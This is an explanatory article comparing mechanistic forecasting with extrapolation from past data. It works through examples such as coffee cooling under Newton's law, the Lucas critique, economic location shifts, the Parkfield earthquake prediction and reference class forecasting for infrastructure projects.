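# Forecasting from mechanisms and forecasting from past events: when each is reliable

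## What separates forecasting from a mechanism from extrapolating the past?

Forecasting methods fall roughly into two families. Extrapolation means taking a pattern in past data (a level, a trend or a frequency) and assuming that it will continue, as a shopkeeper does when ordering the same stock as last December. A mechanistic model derives the forecast from a description of the causes that produce the outcome. For example, an astronomer can work out next year's eclipses from gravity and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon.

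Forecasting from a mechanism and extrapolating the past often give the same answer. The choice between them matters when they disagree, and it matters most when the event has never happened, because then there may be no past pattern to extend. People disagree about whether forecasts of such events can deserve trust in the case of advanced artificial intelligence, and both sides argue partly from older sciences in which the two methods have long records.

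### A cup of coffee

*Measuring Temperature & Newton's Law of Cooling*, a workshop exercise from North Dakota State University, gives the temperature of a cup of coffee over 48 minutes in a 71°F room. The coffee started at 186°F and had cooled to 144°F after 13 minutes. Suppose a forecaster has only those 13 minutes of readings and wants to predict the temperature after an hour.

One option is to extend the past cooling in a straight line. The coffee lost 42 degrees in 13 minutes, or about 3.2 degrees a minute. At that rate it would reach −8°F at the one-hour mark and be frozen in a warm room.

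Newton's law of cooling starts from a cause. Heat flows out of the cup at a rate proportional to the difference between the coffee and the room, which leads to the formula

T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room) × e^(−kt)

where t is the time in minutes and k is a parameter, meaning a number inside a model that someone has to measure or estimate. The gap between coffee and room shrank from 115 degrees to 73 in the first 13 minutes, so about 63% of it remained. Under the law, 63% of whatever gap is left survives each further 13 minutes. That makes k about 0.035 per minute and the forecast for the hour 85°F.

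| Minutes | Measured (°F) | No change | Straight line | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 135 | 144 | 128 | 132 |
| 28 | 120 | 144 | 96 | 114 |
| 38 | 111 | 144 | 63 | 101 |
| 48 | 104 | 144 | 31 | 92 |
| 60 | no reading | 144 | −8 | 85 |

The last reading was 104°F, and the coffee was then losing about 3 degrees every five minutes, so its true temperature at one hour was probably in the high nineties. The prediction from Newton's law is off by about ten degrees, compared with more than a hundred for the line.

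The law gave the better forecast because it contains two facts that the straight line lacks: cooling slows as the gap closes, and it stops at room temperature. It had no advantage in fitting the early data, since both forecasts pass through the same two readings and each has one number to adjust. (Using all six early readings moves neither hour forecast by more than about five degrees.) The law also shows that the forecaster needs to measure the room's temperature, and it can be used to forecast situations that nobody has observed. If someone moves the cup at minute 13 into a refrigerator at 40°F, the law gives about 60°F at the hour, provided k stays the same. The straight line can't produce this kind of conditional forecast ("if the inputs are X, the outcome will be Y") because it has no term for the surrounding temperature.

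Still, all of the law's errors in the table are on the cold side, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *A New Perspective on Newton's Law of Cooling* (2018) reports the same bias in a 300-millilitre sample that started at 100°C. After 35 minutes the law predicted 39.1°C, but the measured temperature was 45°C. *Is Cooling Exponential?*, a statistics exercise on coffee readings by the mathematician Stan Wagon, suggests a likely reason. The law's single curve missed a rapid drop at the start, which was captured by adding a second, faster curve with a half-life of about eight minutes, against 51 for the slow one. The exercise leaves the physical cause as a question for students, but plausible candidates are a cold mug absorbing heat and evaporation from the hot surface. The law gets the shape of the curve right but leaves out some causes of cooling, so anyone who estimates k from the first 13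 minutes mistakes a brief burst of cooling for the permanent rate.

### No change, trend and base rate

The table's third column shows the simplest kind of extrapolation, the no-change forecast, which uses the latest value as the prediction. For some series, this is the best forecast available. Nau (2014), in *Principles and risks of forecasting*, describes the random walk, a series that moves by independent random steps. If those steps average zero, the last value is the best guess for any later date, and only the margin of error grows as the forecast extends further ahead. Nau also warns that random walks tend to show peaks and valleys that can be mistaken for real patterns.

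A trend forecast extends a direction of movement, as the straight line did with the coffee. The forecaster has to decide which curve to extend and how far back to look, and the data alone don't determine either choice.

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. It extrapolates across cases instead of across time. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, gives the example of a job applicant. The estimated chance that the applicant stays more than a year is the share of the last 50 people hired for that job who did. A café owner with records of 50 earlier cups in the same room could likewise forecast how the coffee cools. The forecast would probably be more accurate than one from Newton's law of cooling, because the records would include the effects of the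 mug and evaporation even if nobody understood them. The method depends on choosing the right past cases, which is often much harder than it is for coffee.

### From curve-fitting to simulation

Real forecasting methods fall between extending a straight line and modelling the full physical process, and forecasters applied nearly all of them to the same question during the Covid-19 pandemic. Among those with the least mechanism was the "cubic model" of US deaths, which the White House Council of Economic Advisers publicised in May 2020 and the Washington Post attributed to the economist Kevin Hassett. It showed deaths falling to almost nothing by mid-May. In StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explained that the model treated the logarithm of daily deaths as a cubic function of the date, with four fitted numbers and no reference to infection. Run backwards,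 the same formula gives millions and then billions of deaths in December 2019. Lumley had no objection to using such a curve to smooth noisy data, but wrote that any success as a forecast for June would be "entirely an accident".

Ordinary time-series models are a more careful method than this, since they estimate how a series has tended to move and how uncertain the next steps are, but they too contain nothing about the subject being forecast. Some models go a step further by including causes, but without deriving their effects. *Forecasting data and methods* describes one for hourly electricity demand in a hot region, with temperature, the economy, population, time of day and day of the week as inputs. Modelers choose the inputs by common sense and use past data to estimate how much each one counts.

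Epidemiologists can go further because they know how infections spread. NFIDD's *Forecasting models*, part of a course on infectious-disease forecasting, sorts models by how much of that knowledge they include. Compartmental models divide the population into groups, typically susceptible, infected and recovered people, and calculate the flows between them. Agent-based models simulate individuals. Semi-mechanistic models fall between these and purely statistical models. Typically, an equation generates new infections from recent ones, while the number of people each patient infects varies from week to week as a random walk estimated from the data. Such a model is a hybrid because known causes determine part of its structure and past data supply the rest. Forecasters contributed models from all these groups to the US and European Covid-19 forecast hubs.

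How much a model assumes about causes is separate from how many numbers it can adjust, and NFIDD rightly warns against reading this scale as running from simple to complicated. Newton's law has a great deal of mechanism and one fitted number. An image classifier that separates cats from dogs may have millions of fitted numbers and no account of animals. Lumley's example on StatsChat is that such a classifier, given a picture of a turkey, is likely to return "cat" or "dog" with great confidence. Mechanism often makes a model simpler, because knowing the cause rules out most of the curves that could otherwise be considered.

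### A difference of degree

Forecasting with Newton's law of cooling also relies on past data. The value of k came from 13 minutes of readings, and physicists accept the law because it has matched the cooling of many objects, with known exceptions. For example, it is only approximate when the warm object sets the surrounding air moving. Anyone who forecasts with the law also assumes that heat will keep flowing as it has in the past.

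Extrapolation relies on an unstated assumption about causes. A planner who projects a town's population by extending the trend of the last ten years assumes that births, deaths and migration will continue much as before. The forecast fails if these change enough to break the pattern, which forecasters call structural change.

The straight line held the rate of cooling fixed, while Newton's law held k fixed and let the rate change. In general, an extrapolation assumes a stable pattern in the outcome, while a mechanistic model assumes a stable underlying relationship, which can produce an outcome that looks nothing like the past. A curve-fitter who happened to choose an exponential with a floor at 71°F would have made the same forecast as Newton's law. Only the reason for choosing the curve would differ, but a forecaster needs that reason to judge how far to trust the curve beyond the data.

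The reason behind a forecast can be wrong. Hassett, who produced the cubic model, had also written a 1999 book predicting that the Dow Jones share index would reach 36,000 within a few years. His theory was that investors were overrating the risk of shares and would soon correct their mistake, but they did not. Lumley still considers this the better kind of attempt, because it failed through a wrong theory rather than the lack of one. That is a fair point about method, though the forecast still misled anyone who bought shares because of it.

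### The inside view and the outside view

Many discussions of forecasting distinguish the inside view from the outside view, which overlaps with the distinction between mechanisms and past events and causes some confusion. The psychologists Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People who take the inside view predict from their plans and from scenarios of how the work will go, and their forecasts are too optimistic. People who take the outside view set those details aside and predict from how similar cases turned out.

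Their best-known example comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making, and each member wrote down how long they thought it would take. Kahneman then asked a colleague, Seymour, how comparable teams had fared. As Kahneman retells it in McKinsey Quarterly, Seymour estimated that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of no successful team that had taken less than seven years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. Seymour had not used this knowledge in his own written estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

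EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the usual definition of an inside view, prediction from an understanding of the details of a problem, and a mechanistic model fits it. But the curriculum team forecast from a plan, with no equation for writing curricula, no measured parameters and no record of earlier successes with their method. Evidence that people forecast badly from plans therefore gives little reason to distrust forecasts from Newton's law.

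The meaning of "outside view" has also broadened. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained that people now apply the term to reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, correction for suspected bias, averages of several methods, and distrust of anything that sounds weird. Kokotajlo roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on Kokotajlo's lists of both inside and outside views. Studies had shown that reference classes improve forecasts in some settings, and Kokotajlo worried that people were citing this evidence to support practices the studies never tested. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they were using.

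A commenter replied that most items on the list belong together because they are statistical reasoning that makes no real use of a causal model. Deferring to experts, for example, relies on how often experts are right, and dismissing a flyer about a secret cancer cure relies on a reference class of strange claims on flyers. The commenter conceded that averaging several methods fits the group poorly, and that the existing evidence counts for less the more a method differs from the ones studied. Given that concession, most of Kokotajlo's case still holds, because two methods can share a logical form and have very different track records, as the no-change forecast and the straight line did with the coffee.

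### Scoring a forecast

Track records need a scoring method, and the standard one has two parts. The forecaster tests the model out-of-sample, that is, on data that played no role in building or fitting it, and compares its errors with those of a simple benchmark, usually no change for a series and the base rate for a yes-or-no event. How much smaller the model's errors are is its skill:

skill = 1 − (average error of the method ÷ average error of the benchmark)

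A perfect method scores 1, a method no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Over the seven coffee readings after minute 13 in NDSU's data, the no-change forecast is off by 27 degrees on average, Newton's law by 8 and the straight line by 38. Newton's law therefore has a skill of 0.72, and the line has a skill of −0.41. Although the coffee was cooling, forecasting no change was more accurate than extending the trend. One cup can't establish a general rule, but Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, cites a test on annual sales of 98 consumer products, up to five years ahead, in which forecasting no change was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods.

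Without a benchmark, a forecaster's score can look better than it is. In 1884 a US Army sergeant, J. P. Finley, issued 934 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur, and 917 (98.2%) were correct. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.5%. But the measure of error also has to suit the use of the forecast. Finley predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have predicted none, so few people in the path of a tornado would choose to judge the forecasts by the percentage correct.

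Forecasters should not judge a model by how closely it matches the data they built it from, because a curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of readings. A polynomial with six adjustable numbers passes exactly through all six coffee readings from the first 13 minutes, but its prediction for five minutes later is about −977°F, well below absolute zero.

Even professionals can mistake a close fit to past data for an ability to forecast. In 1945 the economist Milton Friedman, asked to help find a heat-resistant alloy for turbine blades, fitted an equation to test data on earlier alloys. The fit was excellent by every statistical measure. He used the equation to design two new alloys that it predicted would last several hundred hours, but both broke in under four hours in the laboratory. Armstrong also reports that models of interest rates that accounted for as much as 99.6% of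 past variation forecast rates one month ahead less accurately than assuming no change. Fit does have some predictive value, especially over short horizons. Across the 1,001 series of a large forecasting competition, the ranking of 13 methods by fit had a correlation of 0.49 with their ranking by accuracy one period ahead, and 0.2 six periods ahead.

Even a fair test covers only the conditions and time span it samples. Nau fitted a standard seasonal model to US housing starts from 1991 to 2005, and its forecasts tracked the first five months of 2006 well. The model would have passed a test that ended in May, but the housing market then collapsed. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore recommends withholding data that spans at least as long as the furthest forecast the model must make, which is much harder for a fifty-year forecast than for a forecast of next month's sales.

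## When does a past pattern stop being a guide to the future?

The housing model that failed in 2006 had fitted fifteen years of data, and the data were sound. The market behind them changed. To see what kinds of change can break a pattern, it helps to write the outcome as a function of its causes:

outcome = F(inputs, parameters) + chance

For the cup of coffee, the inputs are the starting temperature, the room temperature and the time. The parameter is k, and F is Newton's law of cooling. Extrapolation works as long as the inputs keep behaving as they did, the parameters stay the same, and F has the same shape in the new conditions.

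### Five ways for a pattern to break

A past pattern can stop being a guide when an input moves outside its past range. Suppose an electricity company has demand figures only for January to April. Demand falls over those months because people turn off their heating as the days get warmer. Extending that trend puts the year's lowest demand in July, when air conditioners push demand back up. The company has no data from days hot enough to show that rise. Flexible machine-learning models are especially prone to this problem. They assume almost nothing about the process that produced the data, and as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), their behaviour is therefore arbitrary wherever data are missing. Record-breaking weather is one example.

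A parameter can change. If someone puts a lid on the coffee at minute 20, k falls, and a temperature forecast based on the first 13 minutes will be too low.

A past pattern can stop being a guide when a new cause appears. In the Economics Observatory article *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, the economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry fitted a simple model to monthly UK output from 2017 to 2019 and used it to forecast 2020. The pandemic then cut output by far more than the width of the forecasts' 95% range. No analysis of those three years could have shown how much a lockdown would affect output, because no lockdown had occurred in them.

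A past pattern can stop being a guide when an input crosses a threshold. A river behind a five-metre wall floods nobody while it stays below five metres, so a record of years without floods can't be used to estimate the damage at 5.1 metres. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold, above which it grows instead of dying out.

Finally, people can react to the forecast, or to a policy based on it. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure. A forecast of heavy traffic can have the opposite effect, because drivers who believe it may avoid the road. In both cases people's behavior depends on the forecast, which it did not in the past data.

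Whether a failure counts as a parameter change depends partly on how the forecaster wrote the model. If a cooling law includes a term for the lid, putting the lid on changes an input and leaves the parameters the same. Many parameter changes come from a cause that nobody thought to include because it stayed constant throughout the past data. Adding causes can keep a model accurate for longer, but the forecaster then has to predict those causes as well.

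### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas worked out what happens when a government acts on a pattern that depends on people's expectations. His main target was the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Most large statistical models of the economy included it. When economists used those models to simulate permanently higher inflation, the models predicted permanently lower unemployment.

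Lucas argued that the relationship would not survive the attempt to exploit it. In his illustration, sellers know the price of their own product but not the general price level. A baker who can charge more for bread today can't tell whether customers want more bread or whether all prices are rising. Extra demand for bread is a reason to bake more, but a general rise in prices is not, because the baker's costs will rise too. The baker therefore treats part of any surprising price rise as real demand. Adding up all sellers gives

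output above normal = b × s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where b measures how strongly sellers respond to real demand, and s is the share of a price surprise that they put down to their own market. Higher output means more jobs, and so lower unemployment.

Take made-up values of b = 1 and s = ½, in an economy where inflation has averaged 2% and everyone expects 2%.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected | Output compared with normal |
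|---|---|---|---|
| Past year with low inflation | 0% | 2% | −1% |
| Past year with high inflation | 4% | 2% | +1% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | +2% |
| New policy, once sellers expect it | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Return to 2%, first year | 2% | 6% | −2% |

An economist studying past data finds that each extra point of inflation has consistently come with an extra half point of output. The government then raises its inflation target from 2% to 6%. The past pattern predicts that output will stay 2% above normal permanently, and in the first year output is that high. Then sellers learn to expect 6% inflation, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%. If the government goes back to a 2% target, output falls below normal until expectations adjust again.

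The slope of the line can change too. Sellers set s from experience. It equals the variance of relative prices divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the general price level around its expected value. When the two variances are equal, s is ½. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, s drops to ¼, and a given surprise raises output by half as much as before.

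The parameters of an economic model summarise how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A change in policy therefore changes the parameters, and a simulation that holds them fixed gives the wrong answer, however well the model fitted the past. Lucas added that the models' success at short-term forecasting did not answer this objection, because forecasters achieved it by constantly re-estimating and adjusting their equations. This let them track drifting parameters a few months ahead without knowing what caused the drift.

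Expectations can also make a policy's effect larger than estimates based on past data. The economists Hall and Jorgenson estimated the effect of a tax credit for business investment by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. But firms that expect a credit to expire have a reason to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on could have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by assuming firms thought it was permanent. He warned that a more realistic treatment of delays in investment would probably lower that figure.

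Lucas thought economists could still forecast the response to a fixed policy rule that people know and understand, provided the economists estimated how behaviour varies with the rule. He did not think they could forecast the response to a series of unannounced decisions.

The evidence on how far parameters move is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates was breaking up. Both changes loosened the limits on inflation, so the shifts fit the critique. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the US Federal Reserve's sharp turn against inflation in October 1979 had little direct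 effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift, perhaps because bond traders revised their expectations sooner than employers and unions did. Lucas himself expected most adjustment to be slow. The critique therefore gives forecasters reason to distrust an old relationship after a change of policy, but they cannot use it to predict when the relationship will fail.

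### Shifts in the average level

*Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) attributes most failures of economic forecasts to location shifts, which are changes in the average level of the thing being forecast. After such a shift, the model keeps predicting a return to the old average.

A small example shows why a shift in the average does so much damage to forecasts. Suppose unemployment has averaged 5%, and each year half of any gap from 5% closes. If the average rises to 8% and unemployment settles there, a model based on the old pattern forecasts 6.5% every year, which is always 1.5 points too low. Now suppose the average stays at 5%, but only a tenth of the gap closes each year. The model's forecasts are still right when unemployment is at 5%, too low when it is above 5% and too high when it is below, so the errors largely cancel.

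Clements and Hendry showed the same contrast in a simulation with two linked variables. In one run they changed every intercept and feedback parameter by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors but kept the long-run averages the same. The resulting series looked almost identical to the original. In another run they changed only the averages, by three standard deviations, and the break was obvious.

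In 1984 British banks began to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people a new reason to keep money in them. An equation for money demand that had held steady for almost a decade then predicted falls in real money holdings during their fastest rise on record. Nearly all the outcomes from mid-1985 to mid-1989 lay outside the 95% range for forecasts one quarter ahead. The equation had no term for the interest rate on these accounts, because that rate had always been zero. When Clements and Hendry re-ran the same estimated model on changes instead of levels, which removes its pull towards the old average, most of the bias disappeared.

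Trends can shift in the same way. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its earlier rate. As Economics Observatory shows, successive forecasts rose while the outcomes stayed flat. A method that quickly re-estimated the trend from recent data would have cut the typical error by two thirds. Such methods help only after a shift has begun to appear in the data. In November 2021, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, the Bank of England forecast 3.4% inflation for the end of 2022. The actual figure was 9.2%, and re-estimating the trend in 2021 would not have predicted the war.

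The claim that location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure depends on how Clements and Hendry define failure, which is forecasting significantly worse than the model's past fit or record would suggest. A model that was always poor can go on forecasting poorly without failing in this sense, so their theory explains sudden breakdowns better than it explains mediocre forecasts in general. Lucas showed that a model can forecast well and still mislead a government about the effects of its policies, and Clements and Hendry add that a model can correctly predict those effects even when a shift unrelated to policy makes it forecast badly.

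### When the data fit several curves

So far the pattern was real and then something changed. A forecaster can also go wrong when nothing changes, because the past data fit more than one pattern. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles at each step. It may go on doubling forever, or it may follow a logistic curve, which starts in almost the same way and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve is

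N(t) = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

| Step | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 677 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,885 | 970 |

At step 5 the curves differ by about 3% at most, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By step 15 the unlimited curve is more than thirty times as high as the one with a ceiling of 1,000. A logistic curve falls short of pure doubling by roughly the percentage of the ceiling it has already reached. Someone whose counts are accurate to within 5% therefore can't detect a ceiling until the quantity has reached about a twentieth of it, and can't estimate its height until later still. Knowing what causes the growth can reveal the ceiling much earlier. For example, if the quantity is the number of infected people on a ship carrying 1,000, the ceiling is known from the first day.

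Statisticians who study floods and other extremes face the same difficulty, since the level that matters may be higher than any on record. Their main tool, which Engelke and colleagues describe, is extreme value theory. For most common distributions, the part above a high threshold comes close to one family of curves, so forecasters can use moderately large floods to estimate larger ones. But they still have to estimate a shape parameter from a few observations. Suppose a river exceeds 3 metres in one year out of ten, and the scale of the excess is half a metre. The level it exceeds in one year out of a thousand is then 4.5, 5.3 or 6.8 metres for a shape parameter of −0.2, 0 or 0.2 respectively. A few decades of records may not be enough to tell which value is right.

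In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Replying that this assumption has worked well so far is circular, because it assumes that what worked in the past will keep working. Bertrand Russell, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), gave the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. Each meal gives the chicken more reason to expect another, but someone who knows a little about farming would see that each meal also brings the chicken closer to slaughter weight, and would forecast its death from the same record.

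Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even someone who trusts the past must decide which pattern in it to extend. His example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before some future date, say the start of 2050, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two patterns fit the evidence equally well. But extending the first predicts that an emerald first examined in 2050 will be green, while extending the second predicts that it will be blue. Goodman's solution was to extend "green", because people have long used that word to make predictions and have no such history with "grue".

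A forecaster can't settle the question by collecting more emeralds before 2050. "Grue" is absurd in practice because of what else we know, such as the chemistry that gives emeralds their colour, which doesn't depend on the date. Hume's doubt applies to mechanisms like this one too, but they let a forecaster draw on far more evidence than the past series alone provides.

### The Parkfield earthquake

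A short record and a plausible mechanism can mislead together, as they did at Parkfield, California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck this section of the San Andreas fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, averaging about 22. In 1985, *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, by Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey, forecast the next one for around the start of 1988. The 95% range was 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993.

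They got such a narrow range by leaving out the 1934 earthquake. They reasoned that it had come a decade early and that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 made up two normal gaps. A physical model supported this step. In the model, the fault builds up stress at a constant rate, equivalent to 2.8 centimetres of slip a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres, which takes some 21 years to build up again. A smaller shock can set off an earthquake early, as might have happened in 1934, but no earthquake can be late because the fault can't hold beyond its breaking point.

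The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 38 years after the previous one. A dense network of instruments was already in place to record it, but Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) reported no obvious precursors in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*.

Critics had objected to the treatment of 1934 well before then. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), Savage estimated that a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for an earthquake between 1985 and 1993. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), he wrote that Bakun and Lindh had dropped the 1934 event because it did not fit. With that event included, a standard 95% prediction interval from all five gaps, treated as independent draws from a bell curve, is still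 centred on 1988 but runs from about 1967 to 2010. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be of much use in planning for an earthquake.

At Parkfield, forecasting from the mechanism did no better than forecasting from the dates of past earthquakes. Scientific American's *Popular Model of Earthquake Prediction Found Faulty* describes a test by Jessica Murray and Paul Segall of Stanford, who used ground measurements to work out when the fault had regained the strain it released in 1966. They found that it had done so by 1987, but fifteen years later there had still been no earthquake. This kind of model has also performed poorly elsewhere. *Fixed recurrence and slip models better predict earthquake behavior* (Rubinstein, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2012) studied repeating earthquakes in California, Taiwan and Japan, and found that assuming a fixed gap between earthquakes predicted them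 better than calculating each gap from the size of the last slip.

Seismologists disagree about what went wrong. One explanation is that a new cause interrupted the pattern. According to *Seismic attenuation and stress on the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield* (2024), the delay is thought to be mainly due to a set of nearby earthquakes in 1983, which reduced the stress on the fault. Bakun and Lindh knew of the largest of these and wrote that its effect on the timing was unknown, but they left their range unchanged. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, doubt that there was a dependable pattern to interrupt. They argue that the evidence for regular earthquakes rests largely on selected data. They also argue that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one and was unsurprising under a simple chance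 model. Five gaps are too few to decide between these views. The fault has not had another magnitude 6 earthquake since 2004. An average gap would have ended in 2026, and the Geological Survey is preparing its instruments for the next earthquake, as Hearn describes in *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (2026).

### Checking a trend against its causes

Forecasters seldom have a full model of the causes, but they often know which way those causes push. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) tested whether this knowledge is useful. They sorted series by the overall direction of the forces acting on them. Growth forces push a series up and decay forces push it down, whatever its recent trend. Sales of a product that a firm is promoting in a good market, for example, are subject to growth forces. Supporting forces reinforce the current trend in either direction. Opposing forces resist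 it, as when employers raise pay because staff are leaving in growing numbers. Regressing forces pull a series towards an average, as with a baseball player's batting.

Their rule was to forecast no change when a trend runs against the causal forces. They tested it on 126 annual economic and demographic series by comparing the no-change forecast with Holt's method, a standard technique that extends the recent trend.

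| Trend and causal forces | Series | Error of Holt's method ÷ error of no change, over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 84 | 0.52 |
| Forces unknown | 22 | 0.67 |
| Conflict | 20 | 1.10 |

Extending the trend roughly halved the error when the forces agreed with it and slightly increased the error when they conflicted. When nobody could identify the forces (the middle row), trends still beat a no-change forecast by a third, so the results don't support a stricter rule that forbids extrapolation until the causes are known to favour it.

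The evidence on conflicting trends is less clear. For forecasts six years ahead, the median error on the 20 series was 19.9% with Holt's method and 11.9% with no-change forecasts, but Holt's method did slightly better on the average ratio of the two errors. Armstrong and Collopy then applied the rule to four more data sets, where no-change forecasts cut the median error by about 17% one period ahead and 43% at longer range. However, nearly three quarters of the one-period-ahead forecasts concerned numbers of US Navy personnel, for which they assumed opposing forces throughout. For a set of Chinese epidemics, they identified the conflict from a slowdown already visible in the figures, not from independent knowledge of causes. Still, the rule improved accuracy in all four sets, including one of product sales and one of economic and demographic series.

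The rule checks only the direction of a trend, though. A cup of coffee at 144°F in a 71°F room is cooling, and the force on its temperature also points downward, so the rule would have allowed the straight-line forecast that ended at −8°F.

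## What can past cases say about an event that has never happened?

Even when an event has never happened, a forecaster can look for a base rate among similar cases. This method suits large construction projects well because hundreds of similar projects already exist, though each is new to the people building it.

### Learning from other people's projects

The members of Kahneman's curriculum team guessed they would need between 18 and 30 months, but they finished eight years later. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this kind of error the planning fallacy, the tendency to make plans close to the best case. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, measured its size across 2,062 projects by comparing final costs and benefits with the estimates at the time of the decision to build.

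| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average shortfall in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 11% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 34% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 6% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 4% |

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, a method for turning such records into a forecast. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and finds where the new project belongs in it. According to figures from Flyvbjerg's work cited in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues), a rail budget needs an extra 40% for an even chance of being enough, or an extra 68% for a 90% chance. A railway that its engineers price at $1 billion would therefore get a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion.

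The method works for railways because many have been built and their costs rise for much the same reasons. Planners are too optimistic, and some deliberately submit low estimates to win approval. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued for years about which matters more, but a forecaster doesn't need to know, because the final costs reflect both. They also reflect floods, strikes and bad ground that nobody foresaw. Flyvbjerg concludes that past outcomes account even for "unknown unknowns", while critics reply that nobody can put a probability on those. Past outcomes can account for the kinds of surprise that earlier projects met, as long as those keep occurring about as often, but not for new kinds. Flyvbjerg accepted in 2006 that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent.

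Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 British transport projects approved after that date ran 5% over budget on average. An earlier Treasury study had found an average overrun of 38%, although it covered large public procurement in general. Part of the improvement is automatic, since a bigger budget turns the same final cost into a smaller overrun. But the method is meant to correct the average, and 62% of the British projects stayed within budgets set to have a 50% chance of being enough. In the United States, where planners instead simulated each project's risks, 53% stayed within budgets set to have a 70% chance of being enough.

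Individual projects remained hard to predict, with the British ones ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (Sing, Kazeem and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it compared reference classes with risk analysis on 33 projects in Hong Kong. The average error was about −1% for reference classes and −17% for risk analysis, yet reference classes gave the better forecast for only 18 of the 33 projects.

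The 61 articles that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed are favourable to the method overall, with exceptions. In one study, it outperformed the alternatives only when the new project was similar enough to those in the class. Narrowing the class to more similar projects makes the forecast more relevant but less reliable, because fewer projects remain. Several articles also warn that sponsors who expect officials to raise their estimates may submit even lower ones. Past overruns would then be a poor guide because people would have changed their behaviour in response to the policy, which is the problem Lucas described.

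### Choosing the class

Project managers often object that their project is unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed that their own project was unique, and 59 gave a score of seven or more out of ten. When the researchers searched a database of 6,219 other projects, they found precedents for all 59 in the same organisation or industry. One manager at a logistics company gave a ten to the first installation in the Czech Republic of a standard software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

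In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, and Flyvbjerg had no data on any such programme. The official proposed using the cost overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, on the assumption that nuclear work would be riskier. This was a sensible way to start collecting money from the industry, but the claim that transport gives a minimum rested on a judgement about what makes projects expensive.

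Every forecast from past cases requires a judgement about which class of events to use, because any event belongs to many classes and its probability can change with the choice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of it, though it is usually seen as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency.

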